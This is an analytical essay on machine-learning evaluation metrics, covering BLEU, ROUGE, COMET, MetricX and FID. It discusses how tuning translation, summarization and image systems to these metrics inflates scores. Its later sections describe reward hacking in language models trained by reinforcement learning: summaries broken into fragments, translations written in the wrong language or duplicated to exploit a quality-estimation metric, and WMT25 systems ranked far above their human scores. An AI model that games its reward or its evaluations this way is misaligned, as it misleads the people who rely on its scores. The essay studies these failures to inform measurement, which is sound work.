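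The reduction in computation was much harder to dismiss. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 for English–German, above every earlier system in the comparison, after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimated that this took about 23 times less computation than the best earlier combination of models. BLEU's main contribution here may have been to show that a design needing far less computation was at least as good.

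Within a year, teams from Aalto University, Alibaba and Charles University had entered transformer-based systems in WMT, where people judged the output. But these systems used other new techniques too, so a high ranking would not show how much the transformer had contributed.

### Images: from GANs to diffusion models

FID scores fell even more sharply. On ImageNet images at 128 by 128 pixels, the best published FID dropped from 27.6 to 18.7 in 2018 with SAGAN, a GAN that uses attention, and then to 7.4 with BigGAN, a much larger GAN. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol reached 2.97 with a diffusion model, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Yang and colleagues say the field performed "gradient descent" on FID for nearly a decade, meaning it kept taking small steps in whatever direction lowered the score.

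Stein and colleagues' human tests support the biggest of these changes, the move to diffusion models. FID is biased against those models, so it probably understated their gain in realism. The tests don't confirm each smaller drop in FID along the way, and the most recent drops are doubtful because generators now get better FID scores than real photographs.

### The case that the metrics drove progress

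A crude metric can be very useful if it is fast. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, half of which would improve its system by one unit and half of which would make it worse by one unit. If BLEU judges 75% of them correctly, roughly its accuracy in Kocmi et al.'s 2021 study, the team keeps on average 37.5 good changes and 12.5 bad ones, for a net gain of 25 units. Suppose instead that the team uses human evaluation, which is always right, but has time for only five tests. On average, the team will find 2.5 good changes and gain 2.5 units. BLEU's accuracy would have to drop to 52.5% for the two approaches to produce the same gain.

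In practice BLEU is probably less accurate for small changes than for the pairs of systems in that study, but it could be much less accurate and still be worth using. The calculation assumes that BLEU's mistakes are random. If BLEU consistently gives higher scores to one kind of bad change, a team that follows it will accumulate those changes.

Large improvements also show up in crude metrics. Neural translation raised BLEU by several points, and human ratings rose too, so researchers didn't need a precise metric to notice an important advance.

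Cheap scoring and shared data also let small groups take part. WMT received 103 submissions from 32 institutions in 2018, including Jadavpur University in India and the University of Tartu in Estonia alongside Microsoft, Facebook and Tencent. The organizers marked entries that used only the training data WMT provided, so a university didn't have to compete directly with systems trained on a company's private data. But the metrics didn't make training cheaper. Google trained its English–French model for about six days on 96 graphics processors, which many universities could not have afforded.

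I find the transformer's later history the most persuasive part of this case.

Vaswani and colleagues also tried their design on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, where BLEU plays no part. A design that merely exploited BLEU's quirks should have failed there. With little adjustment, theirs scored 92.7 out of 100 when it had extra training data, compared with 92.1 for the best earlier parsers trained in a similar way. Its later use in most large language models is even stronger evidence that its success didn't depend on BLEU's quirks.

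Metrics may also have helped by persuading funders. Liberman argues that steadily improving scores justified decades of stable funding before there was any product, and that many small gains added up to usable speech recognition and translation without a major breakthrough. The scores would have justified funding even if they were often wrong about individual ideas, as long as their long-term trend matched real progress.

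### The case against

Many of those small gains may not have been real. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. The share using BLEU alone rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89% of them appeared in no translation paper at those conferences except the one that introduced them.

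Habit and the wish to compare results with older papers probably explain much of this. Reviewers sometimes added pressure too. One was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported METEOR, a rival metric, without BLEU.

Other practices made the comparisons less trustworthy:

- Statistical significance testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and declined sharply after 2016.
- In 2019 and 2020 nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers.
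- In the same two years, 38.5% drew conclusions from systems that had used different data, or data prepared differently.
- 38 papers, or 17.4% of those from 2019 and 2020, combined all these problems: they relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without using sacreBLEU and compared systems with different data.

Differences in data can affect BLEU more than the method a paper is promoting. Marie and colleagues trained the same English–German system twice, once without sentences longer than 120 word fragments and once without those longer than 60. The first version scored 30.9 BLEU and the second 26.6. That 4.3-point gap is about twice the transformer's lead over competing systems, yet papers rarely mention this filtering step because it is so routine.

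A large difference in BLEU can also come from a single sentence. When the reviewers replaced the last sentence of one system's output with one token repeated 10,000 times, its score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. A significance test correctly detected no overall difference between the two versions.

Significance tests only protect against noise, though, not against a metric that favors the wrong system. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English task, a system called NiuTrans beat one from Tohoku University and its partners by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant difference, but human judges ranked the Tohoku system first.

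These findings cast doubt on individual papers more than on the overall trend. If a tenth-of-a-point gain was due to chance, other teams that adopted the method would eventually have found it useless, after some wasted work. The rise from 20.7 to 28.4 is too large to be made up of chance gains, and human evaluation confirmed much of it.

A biased metric could do more lasting damage by discouraging good ideas. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best existing score as the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase it takes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some good ideas fail that test at first. An early neural translation system scored 16.5 BLEU on the English–German test set, well below the phrase-based system's 20.7. Researchers who strictly followed BLEU would have abandoned neural translation, but enough others saw its promise and continued. BLEU also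 undervalued Systran's rule-based translations, and we can't tell whether a fairer metric would have led more people to work on that approach. Teams that drop an idea because of a low score seldom publish about it, so there is little evidence of how often this happened.

### What can't be known without a counterfactual

Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task method systematically, which is one of the strongest claims made for the method. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the method caused the success. Organizers tend to choose tasks with clear goals and plenty of data, which may be easier to make progress on anyway. We would also need to know how many fields adopted the method and made no progress.

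Winning a competition also does not guarantee a useful product. Donoho gives the example of Netflix, which awarded $1 million for the best predictions of its users' film preferences but never put the winning algorithm into use.

To measure BLEU's effect on progress, we would have to compare the real history with one in which researchers had the same computers, data and funding but a different metric. Researchers can partly reconstruct this by having people judge old systems and checking how often BLEU scored the worse one higher. But this only covers systems that were built, so we can't learn from it what researchers would have invented with a different metric, or whether slower but more accurate human evaluation would have led them to the transformer earlier or later.

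Hardt takes a similar view of benchmarks in general. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts the main criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and favor large companies. Hardt still considers benchmarks an engine of progress, but admits that their success is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

Hardt's best evidence is that model rankings tend to carry over from one data set to another, even though the scores do not. Image classifiers that do better on CIFAR-10 generally do better on ImageNet too. When researchers built ImageNot, a data set designed to differ from ImageNet, and retrained the most important ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking stayed the same.

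This is good evidence that competition on one data set can identify better classifiers. It is weaker evidence for BLEU and FID, because they are proxies for quality, whereas a classifier's accuracy directly counts correct answers. If a metric is biased against a type of system, it may produce the same wrong ranking on every data set.

Hardt also warns that rankings of language models are less stable. Models may have seen material similar to the test during training. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change how the top models rank.

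Independent evaluation has also become less common. In DARPA's translation program, an outside institute controlled the test data and the scoring. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare AI models, and the companies select which benchmarks to highlight. A company that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones on which its model did badly, so its rising scores are weaker evidence of progress.

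## Tuning translation and summarization systems to their metrics

A team that keeps a change because BLEU went up has let the metric shape its system, though only slightly. People thought of the change, and BLEU decided whether it stayed. Teams can give a metric much more influence than that. Roughly from the weakest influence to the strongest, they can use it to:

1. Choose between versions. The team scores a few finished systems and keeps the best, as the transformer's designers did when they compared different numbers of attention heads.
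2. Set weights. A statistical translation system ranks candidate translations by a weighted sum of several scores, such as one for matching the source and one for natural wording. In 2003 the computer scientist Franz Och proposed choosing the weights that give the best metric score on a development set, and this became standard practice.
3. Filter training data. The metric scores a large pool of existing translations, and the team trains only on the best ones.
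4. Pick outputs. The system produces many translations of each sentence, and the metric selects the one that users see.
5. Supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The system produces outputs, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The more alternatives we compare with a metric, the more likely we are to select one that scores well for the wrong reason. Setting weights carries little of this risk. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* tuned two weights, one for the length of a translation and one for how much of the source it covered. The best of 36 combinations raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. Changing these two weights can make translations longer or shorter but can't teach the system new behavior, whereas reinforcement learning can because it changes the whole network.

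Teams that pick outputs often use *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which needs no human reference. A program scores each candidate translation with the metric, using the other candidates as references, and delivers the one with the highest average. Suppose that a system produces three translations of a sentence:

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
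| A | – | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 80 | – | 60 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 60 | – | 50 |

The program outputs B, the candidate most similar to the rest. In decision theory, the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss. The ideal translation is unknown, so the program treats the candidates as the translations that might be right, and B has the smallest expected loss. If most of the candidates share a mistake, however, the chosen translation will probably contain it too.

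A team can also score each candidate translation by *quality estimation*, which uses only the source text and the translation itself, and deliver the one with the highest score. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report that of the 36 teams that entered WMT's 2025 translation task, 11 said they used MBR decoding and nine said they used quality estimation.

### Early warnings from BLEU and ROUGE

Google's researchers first trained their 2016 system to predict each next piece of a human translation. They then added about three days of reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU scores of single sentences. For a combination of eight English-to-French models, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6.

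Before this step, the neural system already beat the best phrase-based system by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 points in human ratings. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU points should have raised human ratings by about 0.14. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* lists three possible reasons why people saw no improvement: the test had only 500 sentences, the gain may have been too small to notice, and BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The second reason is quite plausible, since Lavie and colleagues' rough guide is that human judges are likely to confirm a lead only once it reaches about 3 BLEU points. Google nevertheless left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, because the result cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning improved translations as well as BLEU.

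For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60.

Summarization gave a much clearer warning a year later. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus and colleagues, 2017) trained a model on news articles in three ways. One version learned only to imitate human-written summaries. A second started from the first and continued with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L. For each article, training compared a randomly sampled summary with the model's standard one and made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was higher. A third version combined the two objectives:

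Combined loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × imitation loss

The number γ sets the balance between them. Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which version each summary came from.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
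| ROUGE-L only, after imitation | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries typically broke down into fragments near the end. One summary of an article about Formula One includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation-only version's summary of the same article. ROUGE doesn't measure grammar, so a fragment can raise the score if enough of its words occur in the reference.

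ROUGE-2, which was not used in training, only weakly reflected the problem. The unreadable version scored 0.9 points higher on ROUGE-2 than the readable one trained only to imitate, compared with 3.6 points higher on ROUGE-L. The combined version scored slightly higher still on ROUGE-2. A researcher who trained on one kind of ROUGE and checked the result with another would have missed the damage. Paulus and colleagues tried rewarding ROUGE-2 instead, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

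Keeping the imitation objective solved the readability problem and still gave a higher ROUGE score than imitation alone, but the summaries were still unreliable. In the Formula One example, the combined version produced the claim that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes little sense and misstates the article.

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what reinforcement learning can change. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) used it to select sentences from the article, and a separate network then rewrote them. In a test on 100 articles, people found the resulting summaries more relevant and more readable than those of a leading earlier model. Chen and Bansal omitted the scores of Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only version from their comparison because of its poor readability,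 so at least some researchers no longer treated a high ROUGE score as enough.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI led by Nisan Stiennon compared ROUGE with a learned reward. The team had people choose between pairs of summaries and trained a network, the learned reward, to predict their choices. The team then generated many summaries of each text and kept the one that scored highest, either by ROUGE or by the learned reward. Picking by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than picking by the learned reward. But when the team used reinforcement learning to push the learned reward very high, people liked the summaries less.

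### When the metric is learned

Learned metrics agree with people better than BLEU does on many data sets, but that doesn't guarantee they are safer to tune to. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of *metric interference*, which occurs when the same metric or related metrics are used both to develop a translation system and to score it.

They began with data filtering. From a pool of 10 million translated examples, they selected 80,000 either at random or with one of three learned metrics that need no reference translation, then trained a small language model on each set. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. Filtering also seems to have improved translation quality, since BLEU, which was not used for selection, rose from 21.7 with random data to between 23.1 and 26.2.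 A team could therefore be fairly confident that filtering beats random choice, but could not use these three metrics to decide which filter is best, because each is biased toward the model trained on its own selections.

Picking outputs had a stronger effect. Pombal and colleagues used the translation model Tower-v2-7B to generate 20 candidates for each sentence and chose among them by MBR decoding. The table compares this with *greedy decoding*, in which the model writes the most likely next word or word fragment at each step. BLEURT and XCOMET are learned metrics like COMET.

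| How the output was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 39.14 | 38.91 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 44.34 | 42.99 |

Picking by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered BLEU by 4.25 and chrF by 3.48. A COMET lead of that size ordinarily means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high here.

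The fall in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU penalizes any change of wording. Several earlier studies that Pombal and colleagues cite found that people prefer translations chosen with quality metrics to greedily decoded ones. Quality most likely rose, but by less than the COMET scores suggest. Switching back to BLEU would not have solved the problem, because MBR decoding with BLEU barely improved any score, including BLEU.

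The inflation is clearer in scores for single sentences. Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from Tower-v2-7B with those from a larger version of the same model, and COMET and chrF ranked the two translations the same way in over 70% of cases. When they compared the small model's greedy translations with ones selected using COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. They found a similar shift when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation, which is better evidence than a disagreement between two metrics.

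Many teams try to avoid the problem by tuning to one learned metric and reporting another, but this only partly works. In the table, picking translations by COMET also raised XCOMET scores, and in the sentence-level comparison, picking by BLEURT inflated COMET scores, although less than picking by COMET did. Learned metrics tend to have similar designs and training data, so they are likely to share some biases. For English to Chinese, COMET and BLEURT gave conflicting results about the average quality of the translations picked with each metric, which at least gives a warning. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, no pair of learned metrics conflicted in this way, so a team would have had no such warning.

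LLM judges behave in much the same way. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to pick translations from Chinese to English, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Training on quality estimation alone

Pombal and colleagues expected a metric to distort scores most when it is used to pick outputs directly, and less when it only influences training. Their data filtering experiments support this, but they did not test reinforcement learning, which can fail much worse.

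Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation for languages with few translated texts to train on. Because they had no reference translations, they needed a reward based on quality estimation. They chose MetricX-24, which had agreed best with human ratings in WMT's 2024 evaluation, and used it to train LLaMAX3-8B, a language model that can translate about 100 languages.

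For each source sentence, the model writes eight translations, and MetricX scores each from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculates how each one compares with the rest of its group:

Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Scores of −4, −3 and −2, for example, give advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. The advantage depends only on how a translation's score compares with the others in its group, so if all eight translations are bad, the least bad still becomes more likely.

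Before this training, 7.67% of the model's translations were in the wrong language. Afterwards, 92.43% were.

A quality estimation model receives the source sentence and the translation, but not the requested language. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an English sentence was translated into Korean instead of Chinese, and XCOMET gave it 97.9 out of 100. A model that translates poorly into one language can therefore raise its reward by writing in a language it handles better. There were many opportunities for this even at the original error rate. If the wrong-language outputs had been spread evenly, nearly half of all groups of eight outputs would have contained at least one.

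Liu and colleagues report that a quality estimation model can give a perfect score to a copy of the source sentence. Not every such model does this. When the WMT25 organizers gave CometKiwi English source texts as if they were translations, it scored them 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, raised its score in an odder way, by writing every translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference translation, joined onto the rest of its input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

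This is consistent with MetricX's good results at WMT. Ordinary translation systems seldom write the same translation twice or answer in the wrong language, so a metric can agree well with human judgments without being able to detect either fault. Reinforcement learning against the metric then makes these faults common.

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward in two steps. First, they used a program to identify the language of each translation and gave any translation in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. Second, they added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up, which penalizes both missing and added content. The table shows the effect of each step. Its first two columns cover all translations, and the others are averages over translations from seven languages into many others. XCOMET counts a wrong-language translation as the minimum score.

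| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| Quality estimation only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| With language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| With language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The human references averaged 62 word fragments. With only the language check, the translations were too long and spBLEU was lower than for the original model, yet this version had the best XCOMET score. A team that relied on XCOMET would have kept a model that added content not in the source. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to decide how much weight to give word matching, partly because training on one learned metric might inflate scores on others.

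They also had people compare the final model with the original in two translation directions. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the final model's translation in 42% of cases and called it a tie in 34%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. The repaired reward therefore produced a real improvement, at least in those two directions, though the researchers could only repair faults they had noticed.

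### The WMT25 reversal

The most public case of tuning to a metric came at WMT in 2025, where the Chinese technology company Tencent entered Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with only 7 billion parameters. Automatic metrics ranked it first for almost every language pair, but human evaluators ranked it first less often.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built it. After training on translated texts, they used GRPO with this reward:

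Reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × a score from the language model DeepSeek

The system then generated five candidates for each text, and a second model selected one or combined them into a new translation. This second model was trained on the same reward, so the metrics influenced both the candidates and the final translation.

WMT's automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined up to five scores, depending on the language pair. Three came from the learned metrics XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi. The other two came from the language models GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, using a standard prompt called GEMBA. Tencent's reward overlapped with AutoRank because both used a version of XCOMET. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, the reward's DeepSeek score also used GEMBA.

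The organizers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), published the automatic results before the human evaluation in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that tuning could have inflated some of them. They had combined several metrics to reduce the effect, but noted that learned metrics often agree with one another and that some teams had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

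Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in 30 of 31 language pairs, and The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* credited Tencent's models with those wins. Zheng and colleagues claim first place in all 31, but their own results table lists an AutoRank of 11.5 (1 is best) for Bhojpuri. The table also lists a Bhojpuri score of 40.6 on chrF++, a variant of chrF. In the organizers' ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has that score, and Tencent's system has 28.8.

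People evaluated 16 of the 31 language pairs, and the other 15 have only the automatic ranking. Among the 16, AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in every pair except Bhojpuri, but people gave it a higher average score in only two, English to Chinese and English to Korean. Gemini reached the top group in 14 pairs. The table shows some of the human results, with scores out of 100. The human reference is ranked alongside the systems, and a range of ranks means that the difference from neighboring systems was not statistically significant.

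| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

These are impressive results for such a small system. It tied for first in Italian and Korean, and people rated it above the human reference in Chinese, Czech and Russian. In 10 language pairs it was the best of the systems that met WMT's limits on size and openness. Its automatic scores exaggerated its quality, but it translated well in most of these languages.

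### What went wrong in Egyptian Arabic

Tuning probably explains only part of the score of 3.2, even though that score looks like the most dramatic evidence against tuning. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues found that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Educated Egyptians can read the standard language, so these translations may be understandable even though they aren't in the variety the task required. Eight other systems scored below 5, including a commercial translation service and two general-purpose language models that the organizers ran without tuning them.

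The automatic metrics mostly missed this. The table puts some of the preliminary scores beside the human ones.

| System | People | CometKiwi | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 84.1 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 |
| Command A, tuned for WMT | 34.6 | 0.621 | 0.311 | 75.4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 |
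| Online-B, a commercial service | 1.7 | 0.627 | 0.288 | 67.4 |

CometKiwi scored all nine systems that people rated below 5 higher than any of the six that people rated above 50. Its input includes neither a reference translation nor a label for the target language, so nothing directly indicated that the task called for Egyptian Arabic. XCOMET did have an Egyptian reference and still ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first, perhaps because learned metrics are meant to overlook differences in wording when the meaning is the same. GPT-4.1's prompt named the target language, and it ranked Gemini well above Shy-hunyuan-MT. But it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, so naming the language helped only somewhat.

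The organizers didn't trust learned metrics for Bhojpuri, so they used only chrF++, which compares a translation's characters with those of a human reference. Bhojpuri was the only pair where Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first in the automatic ranking. Gemini led both that ranking and the human one. The crude metric detected the kind of failure there that learned metrics had missed in Egyptian Arabic. But chrF++ is not a general solution. The organizers also used it alone for Maasai, where it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, although people scored that system 4.8 and Gemini 9.8.

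The dialect problem can't explain the results in the other languages. In Japanese, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics but between 8th and 12th in human evaluation, and Icelandic has no comparable split between two written varieties. Tuning is a more likely cause in these languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues say only that tuning may explain the discrepancy, and they note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs. Measuring the effect properly would require human judgments of Tencent's system with and without its metric-based training.

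Systems that use metrics heavily do not always fall in human rankings. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Algharb, an Alibaba system that uses both reinforcement learning and MBR decoding. People ranked it first for English to Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, although its AutoRank for that language pair was only 4.2.

Command A comes closest to the missing experiment, because WMT evaluated both the general model and a version that Cohere had tuned for the competition. The tuning included MBR decoding and training on preferences between translations. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as additional training data, so not every change is due to metrics. People judged both versions in eight language pairs. An AutoRank of 1 is best, and the Korean scores are penalties for errors, so closer to 0 is better.

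| Language pair | AutoRank, general → tuned | People's score, general → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
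| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

The tuned version had a better AutoRank in all eight language pairs. Human raters scored it clearly better in the first three, clearly worse in the last two, and not clearly different in the other three. For Egyptian Arabic, its human score fell by more than half, while its AutoRank improved about as much as it did for English to Czech, where the translations did get better.

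## Tuning image generators to FID

A translation system can train on BLEU or a learned metric because each sentence gets its own score. FID can only be calculated for a set of images, normally 50,000, and until 2026 nobody had a practical way to train on it at that scale. Researchers instead tuned image generators to it indirectly, by keeping the designs, settings and outputs that scored well. Even indirect tuning can lower FID without improving the images.

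### Matching class counts

FID relies on features that Inception learned for sorting photographs into ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) therefore suspected that a generator could lower its FID just by producing images that fall into the same classes as the real ones.

They first mapped which parts of a picture affect FID by adding one more generated face to a set of 49,999 and measuring how sensitive FID was to each region of the added picture. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the most sensitive regions were usually outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. These regions coincided with the class to which Inception assigned the highest probability.

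The researchers then tried to exploit this with StyleGAN2, without changing the generator. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception put in each class. They then sampled images from the generator and discarded any whose class was already full, until the two sets had the same counts. For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70. Across five data sets, it fell by 8% to 11%.

In a stronger version of the method, the researchers started with 250,000 generated images and gave each one a weight. They used a program to adjust the weights to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. FID fell to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for photographs of places. The researchers could see no clear difference in the pictures, although an improvement of that size would normally count as a breakthrough. The images with the highest weights had visible flaws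 about as often as those with the lowest.

They also calculated the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions rather than on ImageNet's classes. This distance fell by only 4.3% for faces and 11.1% for places. The selected sets may therefore be slightly better, but most of the drop in FID came from differences that people don't notice. KID uses the same features as FID and fell by 87.5% for faces, so it would not have exposed the problem.

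A similar effect can arise by accident. In a GAN called Projected FastGAN, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones is built on a classifier already trained on ImageNet. That classifier responds to ImageNet's classes, so it may push the generator to reproduce them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 at points where the two had roughly equal FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were noticeably more distorted, and the CLIP-based distance also favored StyleGAN2. The comparison shows that image quality can differ obviously between GANs with roughly equal FID. It doesn't prove that class information leaked into the generator, because the two GANs differ in other ways.

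Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for detecting failed training runs, tracking a single run, and generally for comparing different settings of one generator, though later work has found clear exceptions to the last of these. They warn against relying on FID to compare very different designs, much as Callison-Burch and colleagues did for BLEU.

### When more computation makes FID worse

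When a diffusion model removes noise in more steps, each picture has less numerical error. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) varied the number of steps from 15 to 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022. They generated pictures from the captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and compared them with the original photographs. With more steps, the pictures scored higher on ImageReward, a learned metric trained on human preferences, but FID got worse. ImageReward also rose and FID also got worse when they made the model follow the captions more closely. A team that chose either setting by FID would have got pictures that scored lower on ImageReward.

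To find the cause, Lee and Kim divided FID among directions in the space of Inception features. FID compares a bell curve fitted to the real images with one fitted to the generated images. It is the average squared distance that points move when the first curve is turned into the second with as little movement as possible. By Pythagoras's theorem, a squared distance is the sum of the squared distances along perpendicular directions, so each direction has an exact share of the total. If two sets of images have the same spread but their averages differ by 3 along one direction and by 1 along another, FID is 3² + 1² = 10, and the first direction accounts for 90% of it.

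Inception's 2,048 features give 2,048 such directions. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next largest for 3.8%. The top direction also accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID between 15 and 50 steps.

A direction in feature space has no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim tried to name it. They wrote a pair of opposing descriptions for each of 24 concepts, such as brightness or the number of objects, and used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best matched each description. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave a direction for each concept. The direction that contributed most to FID was closest to the one for simple composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of one clear subject. The extra steps apparently made the generated pictures simpler on average, and so less like COCO's busy photographs.

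Measured by itself, the simple-composition direction accounted for only about two fifths of the increase, so the link to composition is weaker than the largest direction's two-thirds share suggests. The rest of that share reflects whatever else changed along with composition.

FID correctly measured the generated pictures' move away from the COCO photographs, but it would be a mistake to read that as a loss of picture quality. However, ImageReward is also only a proxy, and Lee and Kim did not ask people to judge these pictures. Their experiment is strong evidence about what raised FID, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the 50-step pictures.

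The effect also depends on the reference images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested the same generator against six image collections. More steps improved FID for two collections of faces and worsened it for COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. The sixth collection fell in between.

To explain this, Lee and Pak measured *precision*, which is how well the generated images fit within the real data, and *recall*, which is how much of the real data's variety they cover. FID followed precision more closely for the faces and recall more closely for the three varied photograph collections. On those three, a generator could therefore lower its FID by covering more kinds of scenes, even if each picture got worse. Replacing FID with KID, or Inception with DINOv2, did not remove the dependence on the reference images.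 Six collections are too few to establish a general rule, and Lee and Pak used different captions for each, so the generated images differed as well as the references.

### Real photographs with a worse score than generated ones

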